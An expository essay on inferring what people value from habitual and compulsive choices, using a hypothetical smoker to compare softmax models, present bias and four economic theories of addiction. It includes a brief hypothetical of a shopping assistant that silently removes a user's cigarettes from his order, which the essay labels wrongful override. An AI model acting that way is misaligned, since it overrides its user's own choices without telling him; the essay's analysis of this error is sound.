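# Inferring what people value from compulsive and habitual behavior

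## Why repeated choices can mislead about what a person wants

Preference inference means trying to work out what a person values from what the person does. Economists use records of choices, such as which cars people buy and trade, to predict how a new tax would affect them. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the goals that would best explain a sequence of someone's actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and show that their mathematics is closely related.

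The approach works well for many choices. A driver who keeps taking flat roads, for example, probably prefers them. Rawat and Rust describe an application to 110 million Google Maps trips, in which researchers estimated how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and used the estimates to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Dana, a hypothetical smoker, has a cigarette every evening. She says she wants to stop, and she regrets having started. A shopping assistant on her phone would have a record of hundreds of evenings of smoking but only a few sentences about quitting. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses nearly the same case, a daily smoker who wishes to quit, to argue that a model may predict someone's behavior well and still fail to identify what she values.

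Dana's *stated interest* is what she says she wants for herself, in this case to stop smoking. Her *latent utility* is the ranking of outcomes that an analyst attributes to her, which nobody observes directly. To infer that ranking from her behavior, the analyst needs an *observation model*, an assumption about how a person's utility, beliefs and biases produce their observed behavior.

Every method of inferring preferences has to assume something about how the person plans. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that this assumption is needed because many different pairs of goals and planning processes generate the same behavior. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that a biased user in one environment and an unbiased user in a rescaled environment can look identical to an observer.

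### How a preference learner works

The usual procedure is Bayesian. The analyst writes down candidate utilities for Dana and gives each a prior probability, meaning how plausible it is before any evidence comes in. For each candidate, the observation model then supplies the probability that a person with that utility would have acted as Dana did. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$P(U \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) \;\propto\; P(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid U)\,P(U)$$

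Here $U$ is a candidate utility and $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the observed actions. Evans and colleagues describe this as inverting a model of decision-making, because it takes a model that predicts actions from wants and uses it to infer wants from actions.

What remains is the probability of an action given a utility. The common choice is the *softmax* rule, which many authors call Boltzmann rationality:

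$$P(a) \;\propto\; e^{\alpha\,EU(a)}$$

$EU(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$, the probability-weighted average value of its consequences. The number $\alpha$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\alpha = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. The rule allows for mistakes, but makes them rarer the more expected utility they lose.

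Researchers justify the rule in different ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents it as a model of someone who perceives the utility of each option with some distortion. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. In the economists' version that Rawat and Rust set out, the person always takes the best option, and her choices look random only because she responds to passing factors that the observer cannot see. In this version, every cigarette Dana smoked was the best choice that night, perhaps because of a bad day at work that the phone did not register. An analyst who adopts it has assumed, before looking at any data, that she never smokes against her own preferences.

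### An error that recurs every evening

Suppose an evening with a cigarette is worth either one unit more to Dana than an evening without, or one unit less. With $\alpha = 1$, softmax gives a probability of 0.73 that she smokes on a given evening if she prefers smoking, and 0.27 if she prefers not to. Each evening of smoking in her record therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers smoking by about 2.7.

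Suppose the analyst starts by trusting her, with prior odds of ten to one that she would rather not smoke. After seven evenings, the odds are about 110 to one that she would rather smoke. After a month, her stated interest has no practical effect on the estimate, to the extent that it was included through the prior.

Adding more noise to the model does not solve the problem. With two options, softmax never gives the less valued one a probability above one half, whatever the value of $\alpha$. A person who prefers not to smoke should then smoke on at most about half of her evenings, and the chance of her smoking thirty evenings in a row is at most about one in a billion. Dana's errors all go in the same direction, unlike random ones, so a softmax learner can fit her record only by inferring that she prefers to smoke.

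*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tests this remedy on simulated short-sighted people. It compares inference from their feedback using a default noise level, a fitted noise level, and the true model of the bias. Fitting the noise level helped somewhat, but it could not always capture systematically biased behavior.

Repeated choices can mislead an analyst who treats each one as independent of the others. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a commuter who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. If the analyst holds the commuter's goals fixed, softmax still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day, because it doesn't use past actions to predict the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies,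 which are rules for what to do in each situation. Four days of route A then make a fifth likely, without any change in the commuter's assumed goals. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, their model predicted real players far better than softmax did, and about as well as a model that imitated large amounts of human data.

That approach would predict that Dana will smoke tomorrow without assuming that she loves smoking. It would not reveal whether she does, since Laidlaw and Dragan supplied the goals in their experiments rather than inferring them. Steinhardt and Evans warn in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum that a model can predict observed behavior accurately and still be wrong about the hidden variables behind it. A recent example is the study by Kim and colleagues, who let the number of steps that a person looks ahead vary with the situation, whereas the standard method assumes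 that people plan over the whole future. Their model raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 0.549 to 0.647 in a street-crossing task with 52 participants, and from 0.629 to 0.718 in a driving task with 47. The improvement came from a better account of planning, and the inferred goals remained consistent with those from the standard method.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call the assumption of a nearly optimal human a big limitation, and instead model a person who starts out badly and improves with experience. This model suits someone new to a game, but Dana has had years of practice, and nothing in her record suggests that more evenings will bring her behavior into line with what she says.

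Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much the wrong observation model harms inference. They used simulated people because nobody knows the true utilities of real ones. They built in one bias at a time, such as short-sightedness or optimism, and checked how much probability the inference assigned to the true goals. Treating a systematic bias as noise could do worse than making no inference and keeping the prior. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon, and a softmax learner infers that the small reward is nearly as good. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias did better than assuming noise, even when the assumed strength was wrong. That finding transfers less easily to real smokers than the finding about the harm of assuming noise, because smokers can have several biases and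 nobody tells the researcher which ones.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that a slightly wrong observation model can in the worst case produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goals, but that under mild assumptions about behavior the error is at most proportional to the flaw in the model. This is reassuring when the flaw is small. If Dana really does prefer not to smoke, though, the flaw is large, because softmax predicts she would smoke on at most half of her evenings and she smokes on all of them.

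### Impatience and present bias

A better observation model for Dana has to specify what kind of deviation recurs every evening. One candidate is a deviation in how she discounts future rewards. The standard model assumes stable goals, optimal plans and *exponential discounting* (Peysakhovich, 2018, *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*). Under exponential discounting, a reward $t$ days away counts for $\delta^t$ of its full worth, where $\delta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so each further day of delay shrinks the value by the same factor (Heller, 2026, *Hyperbolic discounting and time-inconsistent strategic behaviour*). A person who discounts this way can be very impatient, but she does not reverse a plan merely because the time to carry it out has arrived.

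*Present bias* is extra weight on the present moment. In the usual formula everything later than now takes an additional factor $\beta$, smaller than 1, so that a reward $t$ days away counts for $\beta\delta^t$ while a reward now counts in full. (Evans and colleagues use a smooth hyperbolic curve, which has a similar effect.)

Say that a cigarette gives Dana 6 units of pleasure at once and costs her 10 units the next day, and let $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$. On Monday she considers smoking on Tuesday evening. Both the pleasure and the cost lie in the future, so both take the factor $\beta$:

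$$0.5 \times (0.9 \times 6 - 0.81 \times 10) = -1.35$$

She plans not to smoke. On Tuesday evening the pleasure is immediate and only the cost lies ahead:

$$6 - 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 10 = +1.5$$

She smokes, although she has learned nothing new and her utilities are the same as on Monday. The same change of mind can happen again on Wednesday, and she may or may not foresee it. *Sophisticated present bias*, a chapter of an online text on behavioral economics, notes that people who anticipate their own change of mind may choose differently from the start.

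Suppose an analyst knows that the next-day harm is 10 but assumes exponential discounting with $\delta = 0.9$. Under that assumption, smoking is worthwhile only if the pleasure exceeds 9. The nightly record of smoking will therefore lead the analyst to estimate the pleasure at more than 9, when its true value is 6.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Dana's neighbor Omar, also invented, has no present bias but is very impatient, with $\delta = 0.45$. His sum that evening is $6 - 0.45 \times 10 = +1.5$, the same as hers. A day ahead it is still positive, at about 0.7, so he plans to smoke, does so, and feels no conflict about it. Their evening records are identical, but their intentions beforehand differ.

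Habit and compulsion, as well as present bias, can explain why a person smokes a cigarette she says she does not want. Behavior is *habitual* when a situation or a stored value triggers it regardless of how much the person values the outcome now, as when Dana lights up on the balcony before thinking about it. It is *compulsive* when the person feels driven to it and continues despite recognizing the harm and trying to stop. A habit can suit the person who has it, so evidence that an action is automatic does not show that it is unwanted. The main theories of addiction disagree about which of these descriptions fits a smoker like Dana, and about what she wants if one does.

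### Wrongful endorsement and wrongful override

A system that acts on its inferences about Dana and Omar can make two opposite errors. *Wrongful endorsement* is treating a choice as something the person values when they don't. If Dana does want to stop smoking, her shopping assistant makes this error when it uses several hundred past purchases as grounds to add cigarettes to her standing order and send her a reminder at eight each evening. *Wrongful override* is treating a choice the person does value as a mistake and acting against it. The assistant makes this error if it classes Omar's evening cigarette as a lapse and removes the pack from his order without telling him.

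Law has a similar division. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) examines AI systems whose operators owe their users a legal duty of loyalty, like the one lawyers and trustees owe their clients. On the obedience model of that duty, the agent follows the client's directions. On the best-interests model, it uses its own discretion on the client's behalf. Obedience seems to favor endorsement, but it is unclear which of Dana's directions to obey, since she asks for help with quitting on Monday and orders a pack on Tuesday evening.

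Under the best-interests model, the risk is that a system imposes preferences its user doesn't hold. Benthall and Shekman discuss a proposal that such a system should correct its users' inconsistencies over time. It might learn a person's goals on one assumption about patience, then give advice as though the person were more patient. With the numbers above, an assistant that weighed tomorrow at 0.9 would advise both neighbors not to smoke. Dana had already reached that conclusion on Monday, but Omar never had, so the advice would replace his own weighting of today and tomorrow with someone else's. Asking them helps but doesn't remove the risk, because people also say they want to quit when a doctor or a sister would like to hear it.

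## What four theories of addiction say the person wants

Economists have four main theories of addiction, which explain in different ways why Dana's smoking conflicts with what she says she wants. If she is a *rational addict*, she prefers smoking, all things considered. If she has *present bias*, she prefers it only when the evening comes. If she has *temptation preferences*, having cigarettes within reach makes her worse off. If she switches between *hot and cold modes*, she can smoke without preferring to. A preference learner could use any of these theories as its observation model, and all four are consistent with her smoking a cigarette every evening.

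One example can illustrate all four theories. A cigarette gives Dana $b$ units of pleasure tonight, compared with an evening without one, and does her $h = 10$ units of harm later, mostly to her health. There is no exponential discounting ($\delta = 1$), so a unit of harm counts the same however far off it is. The analyst knows $h$, sees that Dana smokes every evening, and wants to infer $b$ and the net value $b - h$.

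### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that addictions, even strong ones, usually result from a consistent plan to maximize utility over a lifetime. At each moment a person's utility is

$$u(t) = u[y(t),\, c(t),\, S(t)]$$

where $c$ is her use of the addictive good, $y$ is everything else she consumes, and $S$ is the *consumption stock*, the accumulated effect of past use. The stock grows with use and wears off at a rate $\lambda$:

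$$\dot S(t) = c(t) - \lambda S(t)$$

She chooses the whole future path of $c$ and $y$ to maximize the discounted sum of her utility, within her lifetime budget. For a harmful good such as cigarettes, a higher stock lowers her utility, her earnings or both.

The stock can make every evening worse while giving Dana more reason to smoke. Suppose a newcomer rates an evening without a cigarette at 0 and an evening with one at 4. Years of smoking might have lowered Dana's ratings to −10 and 2. She enjoys her smoking evenings less than the newcomer, which is a form of tolerance, but a cigarette now improves her evening by 12 points instead of 4.

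Whether she smokes also depends on the *full price* of a cigarette, which Becker and Murphy define as its price in the shop plus the money value of the harm it does later. Leave the shop price aside. If the later harm is 10 units for both people, the newcomer loses 6 by smoking and Dana gains 2. If the harm had grown from 10 to 19 over the same years, Dana would lose 7, and her past smoking would discourage her from smoking now. *Adjacent complementarity* is the case in which past use raises present use, because the pleasure of one more cigarette has grown by more than its full price. With quadratic utility the condition is

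$$(\rho + 2\lambda)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

Here $\rho$ is the person's rate of impatience, $\alpha_{cS}$ measures how much a larger stock adds to the value of one more cigarette, and $-\alpha_{SS}$ measures how quickly the damage worsens as the stock grows. Impatience makes the condition easier to meet because future harm counts for less, so Becker and Murphy conclude that people who care little about the future are more prone to harmful addictions.

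When the complementarity is strong, the stock has a threshold. Below it a person's use falls to zero, and above it her use climbs. A temporary shock can push someone over the threshold permanently. Becker and Murphy's examples are a teenager under peer pressure and a soldier in Vietnam. Dana might have started smoking during a divorce, without which she would be a nonsmoker today. On this theory she can be unhappy about that and still be choosing as well as she can. In a later variant, people discover how easily they get addicted only by trying, so she can also regret having begun.

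She smokes only if $b$ is at least 10, so we can infer from her record that each cigarette was worth at least as much to her as what she gave up for it. With $b = 12$, the net value is +2.

That bound depends on what we assume about discounting. Becker and Murphy use what they call a weak concept of rationality, which allows any degree of impatience. Omar, who gives tomorrow a weight of 0.45, would smoke for any pleasure above 4.5. But impatience alone doesn't explain Dana's behavior, because it wouldn't make her reverse her Monday plans.

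Becker and Murphy's theory can explain why Dana says that she wants to quit. They compare some heavy smokers and drinkers, who claim that they "want to but cannot end their addictions", to single people who say that they want to marry but are unable to. On their reading, such a person means that she will stop once she finds a way to raise the long-term benefits sufficiently above the short-term losses. Suppose that quitting would cause Dana 300 units of misery over the next month and bring 250 units of better health afterwards. She would keep smoking, but if a nicotine patch cut the misery to 200, she would quit that day. She might first try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and fail each time without lacking willpower. Becker and Murphy also expect strong addictions to end abruptly, because a person who is going to stop does best to accept a large short-term loss for a larger long-term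 gain.

Their reading suits a smoker who would quit if it were easier, but it is much less plausible for one who asks her sister to hide the pack, because a rational addict can't benefit from losing an option. In *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) object that the theory rules out the problem of addiction by assumption. In Becker and Murphy's sense, an addiction is harmful only in the way that running down an investment is, because the person takes more now and has less later. Forcing a firm to invest more can't help it if it already maximizes profit, and by the same logic no restriction on cigarettes can help Dana.

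A cheaper or less painful way to quit would help her, and so would better information about the harm. Taking away tonight's cigarette would leave her 2 units worse off, because that is its net benefit to her. A tax of 3 units per cigarette would have the same effect, because she would stop smoking and lose that benefit. An assistant using this theory would therefore put the cigarettes back on her standing order, and would not classify that as wrongful endorsement.

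### Present bias and the long-run criterion

Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, keep Becker and Murphy's model and make one change, which is to give the smoker inconsistent preferences over time. In the notation used earlier, and with $\delta = 1$, Dana's utility on evening $t$ is

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\,(u_{t+1} + u_{t+2} + \dots)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, she smokes whenever $b$ exceeds $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. A pleasure of 6 is enough, because the cigarette is worth $6 - 5 = +1$ to her tonight. The day before, it was worth $0.5 \times (6 - 10) = -2$. For any $b$ between 5 and 10, she plans to abstain and then smokes.

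The analyst can infer from her record only that $b$ is at least $10\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.9, the pleasure must be at least 9, but if $\beta$ is 0.2, it can be as low as 2. The analyst needs other evidence, such as her plans, to learn $\beta$.

*Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) distinguishes people who are naive about their present bias from people who are sophisticated about it. On Monday, a naive Dana expects to abstain on Tuesday and would give up nothing to have the pack removed. A sophisticated Dana expects to smoke and would give up as much as 2 units to prevent it. Foresight can also make her more likely to smoke. If past and present use are complements, as in Becker and Murphy's model, someone who is sure she will smoke tomorrow has less reason to abstain tonight.

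Dana now ranks the same cigarette differently on different days, so the analyst needs a rule for which ranking to count as hers. The usual rule is the *long-run criterion*, which evaluates present-biased choices by setting $\beta$ to 1. It values the cigarette at $6 - 10 = -4$. Gul and Pesendorfer (2004), in an earlier version of *Harmful Addiction*, attribute this criterion to both O'Donoghue and Rabin and Gruber and Koszegi, and describe it as the utility of a self at time zero, before the tempting evenings arrive. The criterion has the advantage of matching how Dana views every evening except the present one, but it ignores the extra weight she puts on tonight, when she makes the choice.

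Some economists use a stricter test, calling a policy an improvement only if it makes the person better off from the standpoint of every day. Removing tonight's cigarette fails this test because Dana loses 1 unit from tonight's standpoint. With no cigarettes for a whole week, she would still lose that unit, but tonight she values each of the six later evenings of smoking at −2, so she would gain 11 overall. Gul and Pesendorfer object that the stricter test favors the status quo too much.

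Gul and Pesendorfer also raise a problem about timing. A hypothetical smoker, Rosa, has the same $\beta$ as Dana. A cigarette gives her 6 units of pleasure and 5 of discomfort at once, and does her no harm later. Tonight a cigarette is worth +1 to each of them, so both smoke. The long-run criterion counts Dana's cigarette as a loss of 4 and Rosa's as a gain of 1. Using an example of this kind, Gul and Pesendorfer argue that whether a cigarette counts as a loss or a gain depends on when people experience their utility, and that no choice experiment could settle the matter.

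Gul and Pesendorfer's argument holds for choices people make on the spot, but not for choices they make in advance. A day ahead, Dana values the cigarette at −2 and Rosa values it at +0.5, so Dana would accept an offer to cancel tomorrow's cigarette and Rosa would decline it. The formulas in their own example also imply different preferences a day ahead whenever $\beta$ is below 1. The objection is therefore serious for an assistant that has only a purchase record, and weaker for one that has also seen its user make plans.

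The two theories make similar predictions about demand, including that smokers cut back when they expect a price rise, but they imply different taxes. Gruber and Koszegi estimate that the best cigarette tax is at least one dollar a pack higher if smokers are present-biased than if they are rational. Economists usually justify such taxes by the harm that smokers do to other people. Present bias adds *internalities*, the harm that smokers do to themselves and give too little weight when they decide to smoke.

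With a tax of 3 units, the cigarette is worth $6 - 3 - 5 = -2$ to Dana tonight, so she doesn't smoke. She pays no tax, and by the long-run criterion she gains 4. Removing the cigarette has the same effect. Anything that makes smoking easier at the moment of choice harms her, such as fast delivery or a way to buy tonight and pay next month.

### Temptation preferences

For the present-biased Dana, a pack in a drawer does no harm unless she smokes from it. Gul and Pesendorfer propose that it can. In their theory a person's well-being depends both on what she chooses and on what she could have chosen, so they assign a value to a whole *menu* of options. In its simplest form, the value of a menu $A$ is

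$$W(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The function $u$ is *commitment utility*, which ranks the options as she would if she could bind herself in advance. The function $v$ is *temptation utility*, which measures how strongly an option tempts her when it is in front of her. She chooses the option with the highest sum of the two. The last term subtracts the temptation utility of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not she chooses it.

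Suppose abstaining has $u = 0$ and $v = 0$. Smoking has $u = -4$, a pleasure of 6 minus a later harm of 10, and a temptation of $v = 6$. With a pack in the house, $u + v$ is 2 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, so she smokes, and the menu is worth $2 - 6 = -4$ to her. Without the pack she can only abstain, and the menu is worth 0, so removing the pack makes her better off by 4.

If the temptation weakens to 3, the sum for smoking is −1 and she abstains, but the menu is worth $0 - 3 = -3$ because resisting takes effort. She would still gain 3 units if someone took the pack away. Her behavior wouldn't change, so an analyst who looked only at whether she smokes would see no problem.

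Addiction enters through the strength of the temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer multiply $v$ by a factor that depends on drug use $d$ in the previous period, and add the value of the future:

$$W(d_{t-1}) = \max_{(c,d)}\,[u(c,d) + \sigma(d_{t-1})\,v(d) + \delta W(d)] \;-\; \max_{(\hat c,\hat d)} \sigma(d_{t-1})\,v(\hat d)$$

Here $c$ is spending on everything else, and both maximums range over what the person can afford. They call use *compulsive* when it differs from what the person would have chosen if she could have committed in advance, and a drug addictive when more use makes her more compulsive. They prove that a drug is addictive exactly when $\sigma$ rises with past use. Their definition of compulsion is narrower than the everyday one. It requires only a difference between two choices that an observer could in principle see, not a feeling of being driven.

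For some parameter values, the theory produces a familiar cycle. A person uses more each period, enters a rehabilitation center where the drug is unavailable for a while, and leaves with weaker temptations. Her use then begins to climb again. If she expects to enter rehabilitation soon, she uses more beforehand because she won't be troubled by temptation in the next period.

The theory also implies, unusually, that a tax can leave Dana worse off even if it makes her stop smoking. If a cigarette costs her 3 more units, her commitment utility from smoking falls to −7. The sum is now $-7 + 6 = -1$, so she stops smoking. But the temptation is still there, and the menu is worth $0 - 6 = -6$, 2 units less than before the tax. Milder temptations on later evenings would not make up for this, because she could have abstained before the tax and found it not worth the effort. Gul and Pesendorfer prove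 that a tax which leaves the most tempting option affordable never makes such a person better off, even if the government returns the revenue to her. A ban helps her, provided that she would have committed to not using the drug at all. Lower consumption after a policy change therefore does not prove that smokers have benefited.

These results depend on the assumption that temptation comes only from current use of the drug. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that a tax may help in a more general version, where other spending and future options can also tempt. They treat the choice between versions as an empirical question and cite a February 2002 poll of Connecticut voters on a 61-cent rise in the cigarette tax. Among smokers, 66 percent opposed the increase and 32 percent favored it, while 78 percent of nonsmokers favored it. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that many smokers did not expect the tax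 to improve their lives. But the poll does little to distinguish the theories, because a rational addict would also oppose the tax, and a present-biased smoker might too if the tax took effect at once.

Gul and Pesendorfer treat Dana as one person, not a series of selves with competing interests. Suppose she throws out her last pack on Monday, then visits a friend on Tuesday and accepts a cigarette. Gul and Pesendorfer take both choices as evidence of what she prefers. Throwing out the pack showed that she preferred an evening without the option to smoke. Accepting the cigarette showed only that, once it was offered, resisting was harder than it was worth to her. On their view, the friend harmed her by offering it, and saying that Dana wanted to quit on Monday but not on Tuesday would be a poor defense.

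The theory is attractive for preference inference because the analyst doesn't have to overrule any of her choices. But from the nightly record, the analyst can infer only that $u + v$ is positive. If the temptation $v$ is 6, her commitment utility $u$ could be anything above −6. To find out where it lies, the analyst needs evidence about which menus she would choose for herself.

### Hot and cold modes

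The first three theories assume that Dana is maximizing something when she lights up. Bernheim and Rangel (2002) drop that assumption in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*. They propose that a *cue*, such as a place or smell that she associates with past smoking, can put her into a hot mode in which she smokes regardless of her preferences. In this mode, her attention narrows to smoking and the high. In the cold mode, she considers all her options and their consequences, including the risk that smoking now will make the hot mode more likely later.

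In Bernheim and Rangel (2004), *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, the theory rests on three premises. Use among addicts is frequently a mistake, experience makes people more sensitive to the cues that trigger mistaken use, and addicts understand this about themselves and try to manage it. The appendix to that article gives the central equation. Writing $q$ for the probability that the person uses, it is

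$$V_s = \max_{(a,x)} \Big\{ u_s^a + q_s^{a,x}\, b_s^a + \delta\big[(1 - q_s^{a,x})\,V_{s-1} + q_s^{a,x}\,V_{s+1}\big] \Big\}$$

The person's level of addiction is $s$. It rises by one after she uses and falls by one after she abstains, but it can't exceed a maximum or, once she has ever used, fall below 1. In the cold mode she chooses how to spend the evening, $a$, which can expose her to cues, avoid them or put her in rehabilitation. She also decides whether she intends to use, $x$. The evening's basic payoff is $u$, and using adds $b$. The probability that she uses, $q$, is 1 if she intends to. Otherwise it is the probability that a cue triggers the hot mode, which is zero in rehabilitation.

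Suppose Dana's pleasure from a cigarette is only 2, so each one has a net value of −8. She never intends to smoke. An evening with friends on the balcony triggers the hot mode with probability 0.98, for an expected loss of 7.8. Staying in alone would cut the probability to 0.3, but she would lose 6 units by missing her friends' company, for a total expected loss of 8.4. So she goes out, knowing that she will probably smoke.

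In hot mode, she smokes with the same probability whatever her utility is, so by Bayes' rule, observing those evenings leaves the analyst's prior unchanged and puts no bound on $b$. The assumption that $b = 2$ has to come from another source. Under rational addiction, by contrast, a few weeks of the same evenings rule out any $b$ below 10.

The record does provide some evidence about the cues. If the probability of hot mode were 0.9, an unbroken month of smoking would have only about a 4 percent chance. At 0.98, the chance would be about 55 percent. To explain the unbroken month by mistakes alone, an analyst has to assume that the cues almost always trigger hot mode. The more natural explanation may be that some of the cigarettes were deliberate.

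Bernheim and Rangel allow for deliberate use. In the cold mode, intending to smoke is best exactly when $b$ is at least $\delta(V_{s-1} - V_{s+1})$, the discounted loss from ending up two steps further into addiction. That loss corresponds to $h$, so we can infer the same thing from a cigarette Dana smokes in cold mode as from one smoked by a rational addict. At high levels of addiction, though, if she expects cues to trigger her smoking tomorrow anyway, abstaining tonight gains her little, and the loss might shrink from 10 units to 1. A pleasure of 2 would then be enough to make her smoke on purpose. That choice would be sensible, but it would not show that she likes being a smoker.

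The main argument for this theory is that addicts sometimes describe a choice as a mistake while they are making it. Bernheim and Rangel point out that under the other theories, a person's choice is the best one by her own standards at that moment, so she has no reason to call it a mistake until later. They cite the case of a man who rushed out to find heroin while knowing that it was disastrous for him. The case counts against the other theories, but attention does not easily explain it either, because the man had not overlooked the consequences.

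Bernheim and Rangel's later account, in *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), fits him better. They describe a fast forecasting mechanism in the brain that learns which actions bring short-term rewards in which situations, and they argue that addictive substances act on it directly. The values it has stored can then drive someone to act even when slower reasoning favors doing something else.

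Another of Bernheim and Rangel's objections is less convincing. They argue that the other theories all need the value of one more dose to grow with past use, whereas many users report that the high fades. Both can be true, as Dana's ratings of −10 and 2 show, if evenings without a cigarette get worse faster than evenings with one. The objection is stronger for relapses long after withdrawal has passed, when an evening without the drug should no longer be so unpleasant.

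Bernheim and Rangel are wary of taxes. In hot mode, Dana doesn't respond to the price, so she keeps smoking and the 3-unit tax takes her from −8 to −11, unless the government gives the money back. Such taxes fall most heavily on the people who have lost the most control. Bernheim and Rangel find that the best policy sometimes even subsidizes a substance that people use too much. A ban might still do better than a tax because it can prevent use. The two favor limits on advertising and other cues, *counter-cues* that remind people of the consequences, and voluntary help with self-control. The reminder at eight each evening would be a particularly bad feature for an assistant on Dana's phone because it is itself a cue.

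The standard of welfare here is the cold mode's ranking, and Gul and Pesendorfer question why the cold mode should count as the person and the hot mode as an obstacle. Bernheim's later work suggests an answer. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) argues that research gives reason to doubt a person's judgment only when it shows that she misunderstands how her options lead to outcomes. Dana in hot mode meets this condition if the cue keeps her from thinking about the harm. A present-biased Dana who knows exactly how tonight's cigarette will harm her does not meet it, so the principle does not support using the long-run criterion to override her choice.

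Bernheim also describes a framework he developed with Rangel that defines welfare by what people choose rather than by an underlying objective. An analyst who adopts it no longer has to estimate $b$, but still has to decide what to do when Dana's choices on Monday and Tuesday conflict.

The table gives the example's results, with $h = 10$ throughout. The net value depends on an assumed $b$ of 12 for rational addiction and 2 for the hot mode. For present bias, the net value uses the long-run criterion. The tax effects exclude any refund.

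| Theory | What nightly smoking implies | Inferred net value of a cigarette | Effect of removing it | Effect of a tax worth 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | $b$ is at least 10 | +2 (never below 0) | Loses 2 | Stops smoking, loses 2 |
| Present bias, $\beta = 0.5$ | $b$ is at least 5 | −4 if $b = 6$ | Gains 4 | Stops smoking, gains 4 |
| Temptation preferences | $u + v$ is at least 0 | −4 if $u = -4$ and $v = 6$ | Gains 4 | Stops smoking, loses 2 |
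| Hot mode | No bound on $b$ | −8 if $b = 2$ | Gains 8 | Keeps smoking, loses 3 |

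## What a record of choices can and cannot establish

Dana's nightly record cannot decide between two theories that predict it equally well. Take a rational addict who gets 11 units of pleasure from a cigarette, and a present-biased smoker with $\beta = 0.5$ who gets 6. Both suffer 10 units of harm later. When the evening comes, the cigarette is worth $11 - 10 = +1$ to the rational addict and $6 - 0.5 \times 10 = +1$ to the present-biased smoker, so softmax gives them the same probability of smoking at any noise level. Suppose an analyst thinks Dana is three times as likely to be the rational addict. After an evening on which she smokes, the odds are

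$$\frac{P(\text{rational} \mid \text{smokes})}{P(\text{biased} \mid \text{smokes})} = \frac{P(\text{smokes} \mid \text{rational})}{P(\text{smokes} \mid \text{biased})} \times 3 = 1 \times 3$$

After a thousand evenings, the odds between the two theories are still three to one, the same as the prior odds. Yet by the long-run criterion, the net value of a cigarette is +1 under one theory and −4 under the other.

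The odds can shift a little if the analyst doesn't fix the pleasure $b$ in advance. Suppose every value of $b$ from 0 to 20 is equally likely under both theories, and people choose without noise. A rational addict smokes for half of those values and a present-biased smoker for three quarters of them, so seeing the person smoke on the first evening multiplies the odds of present bias by 1.5, and later evenings don't change the odds further. The factor depends on the range the analyst picked, and would be about 1.17 for a range of 0 to 40.

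### Any utility fits any behavior

The problem also arises outside smoking, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of it. In the paper, a reward function, $R$, represents a person's utility, and a *planner*, $p$, is the process that turns $R$ into behavior. A policy, $\pi$, is the person's rule for what to do in each situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

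Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the world responds to each action and knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, which is more than any phone could collect. Even under this assumption, they prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

For the proof, let $p$ be a planner that produces Dana's behavior, $\pi$, whatever reward function it receives. It then produces $\pi$ whether she loves smoking, hates it, or cares only about something unrelated to it.

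Other ambiguities in preference inference are milder than not knowing how a person plans. Doubling all of Dana's utilities doesn't change what she prefers. If a person plans perfectly but her goals are unclear, an observer can learn more by watching her in other environments, which may not help when the observer doesn't know how she plans. The resulting loss can also be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, whatever a system does on someone's behalf, its loss is at least half of the largest loss possible under some possible reward function.

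The theorem still applies if the record includes Dana's own statements, because talking is also behavior. A planner could make her say she wants to quit regardless of what she actually wants. To use her words as evidence, the analyst has to assume they depend on her utility in some particular way.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

A natural reply is that a planner which ignores a person's goals is a contrived explanation, and that we should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They then construct three *degenerate* pairs of a planner and a reward function, which fit the policy perfectly but are useless as accounts of what someone wants:

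$$(p_\pi,\, 0), \qquad (p_g,\, R_\pi), \qquad (-p_g,\, -R_\pi)$$

In $(p_\pi, 0)$, the reward is zero for everything and the planner does not depend on it. Dana wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. In $(p_g, R_\pi)$, the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On Monday she wanted to say she wouldn't smoke, and on Tuesday she wanted to smoke. The pair $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ reverses both the planner and the reward, so she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

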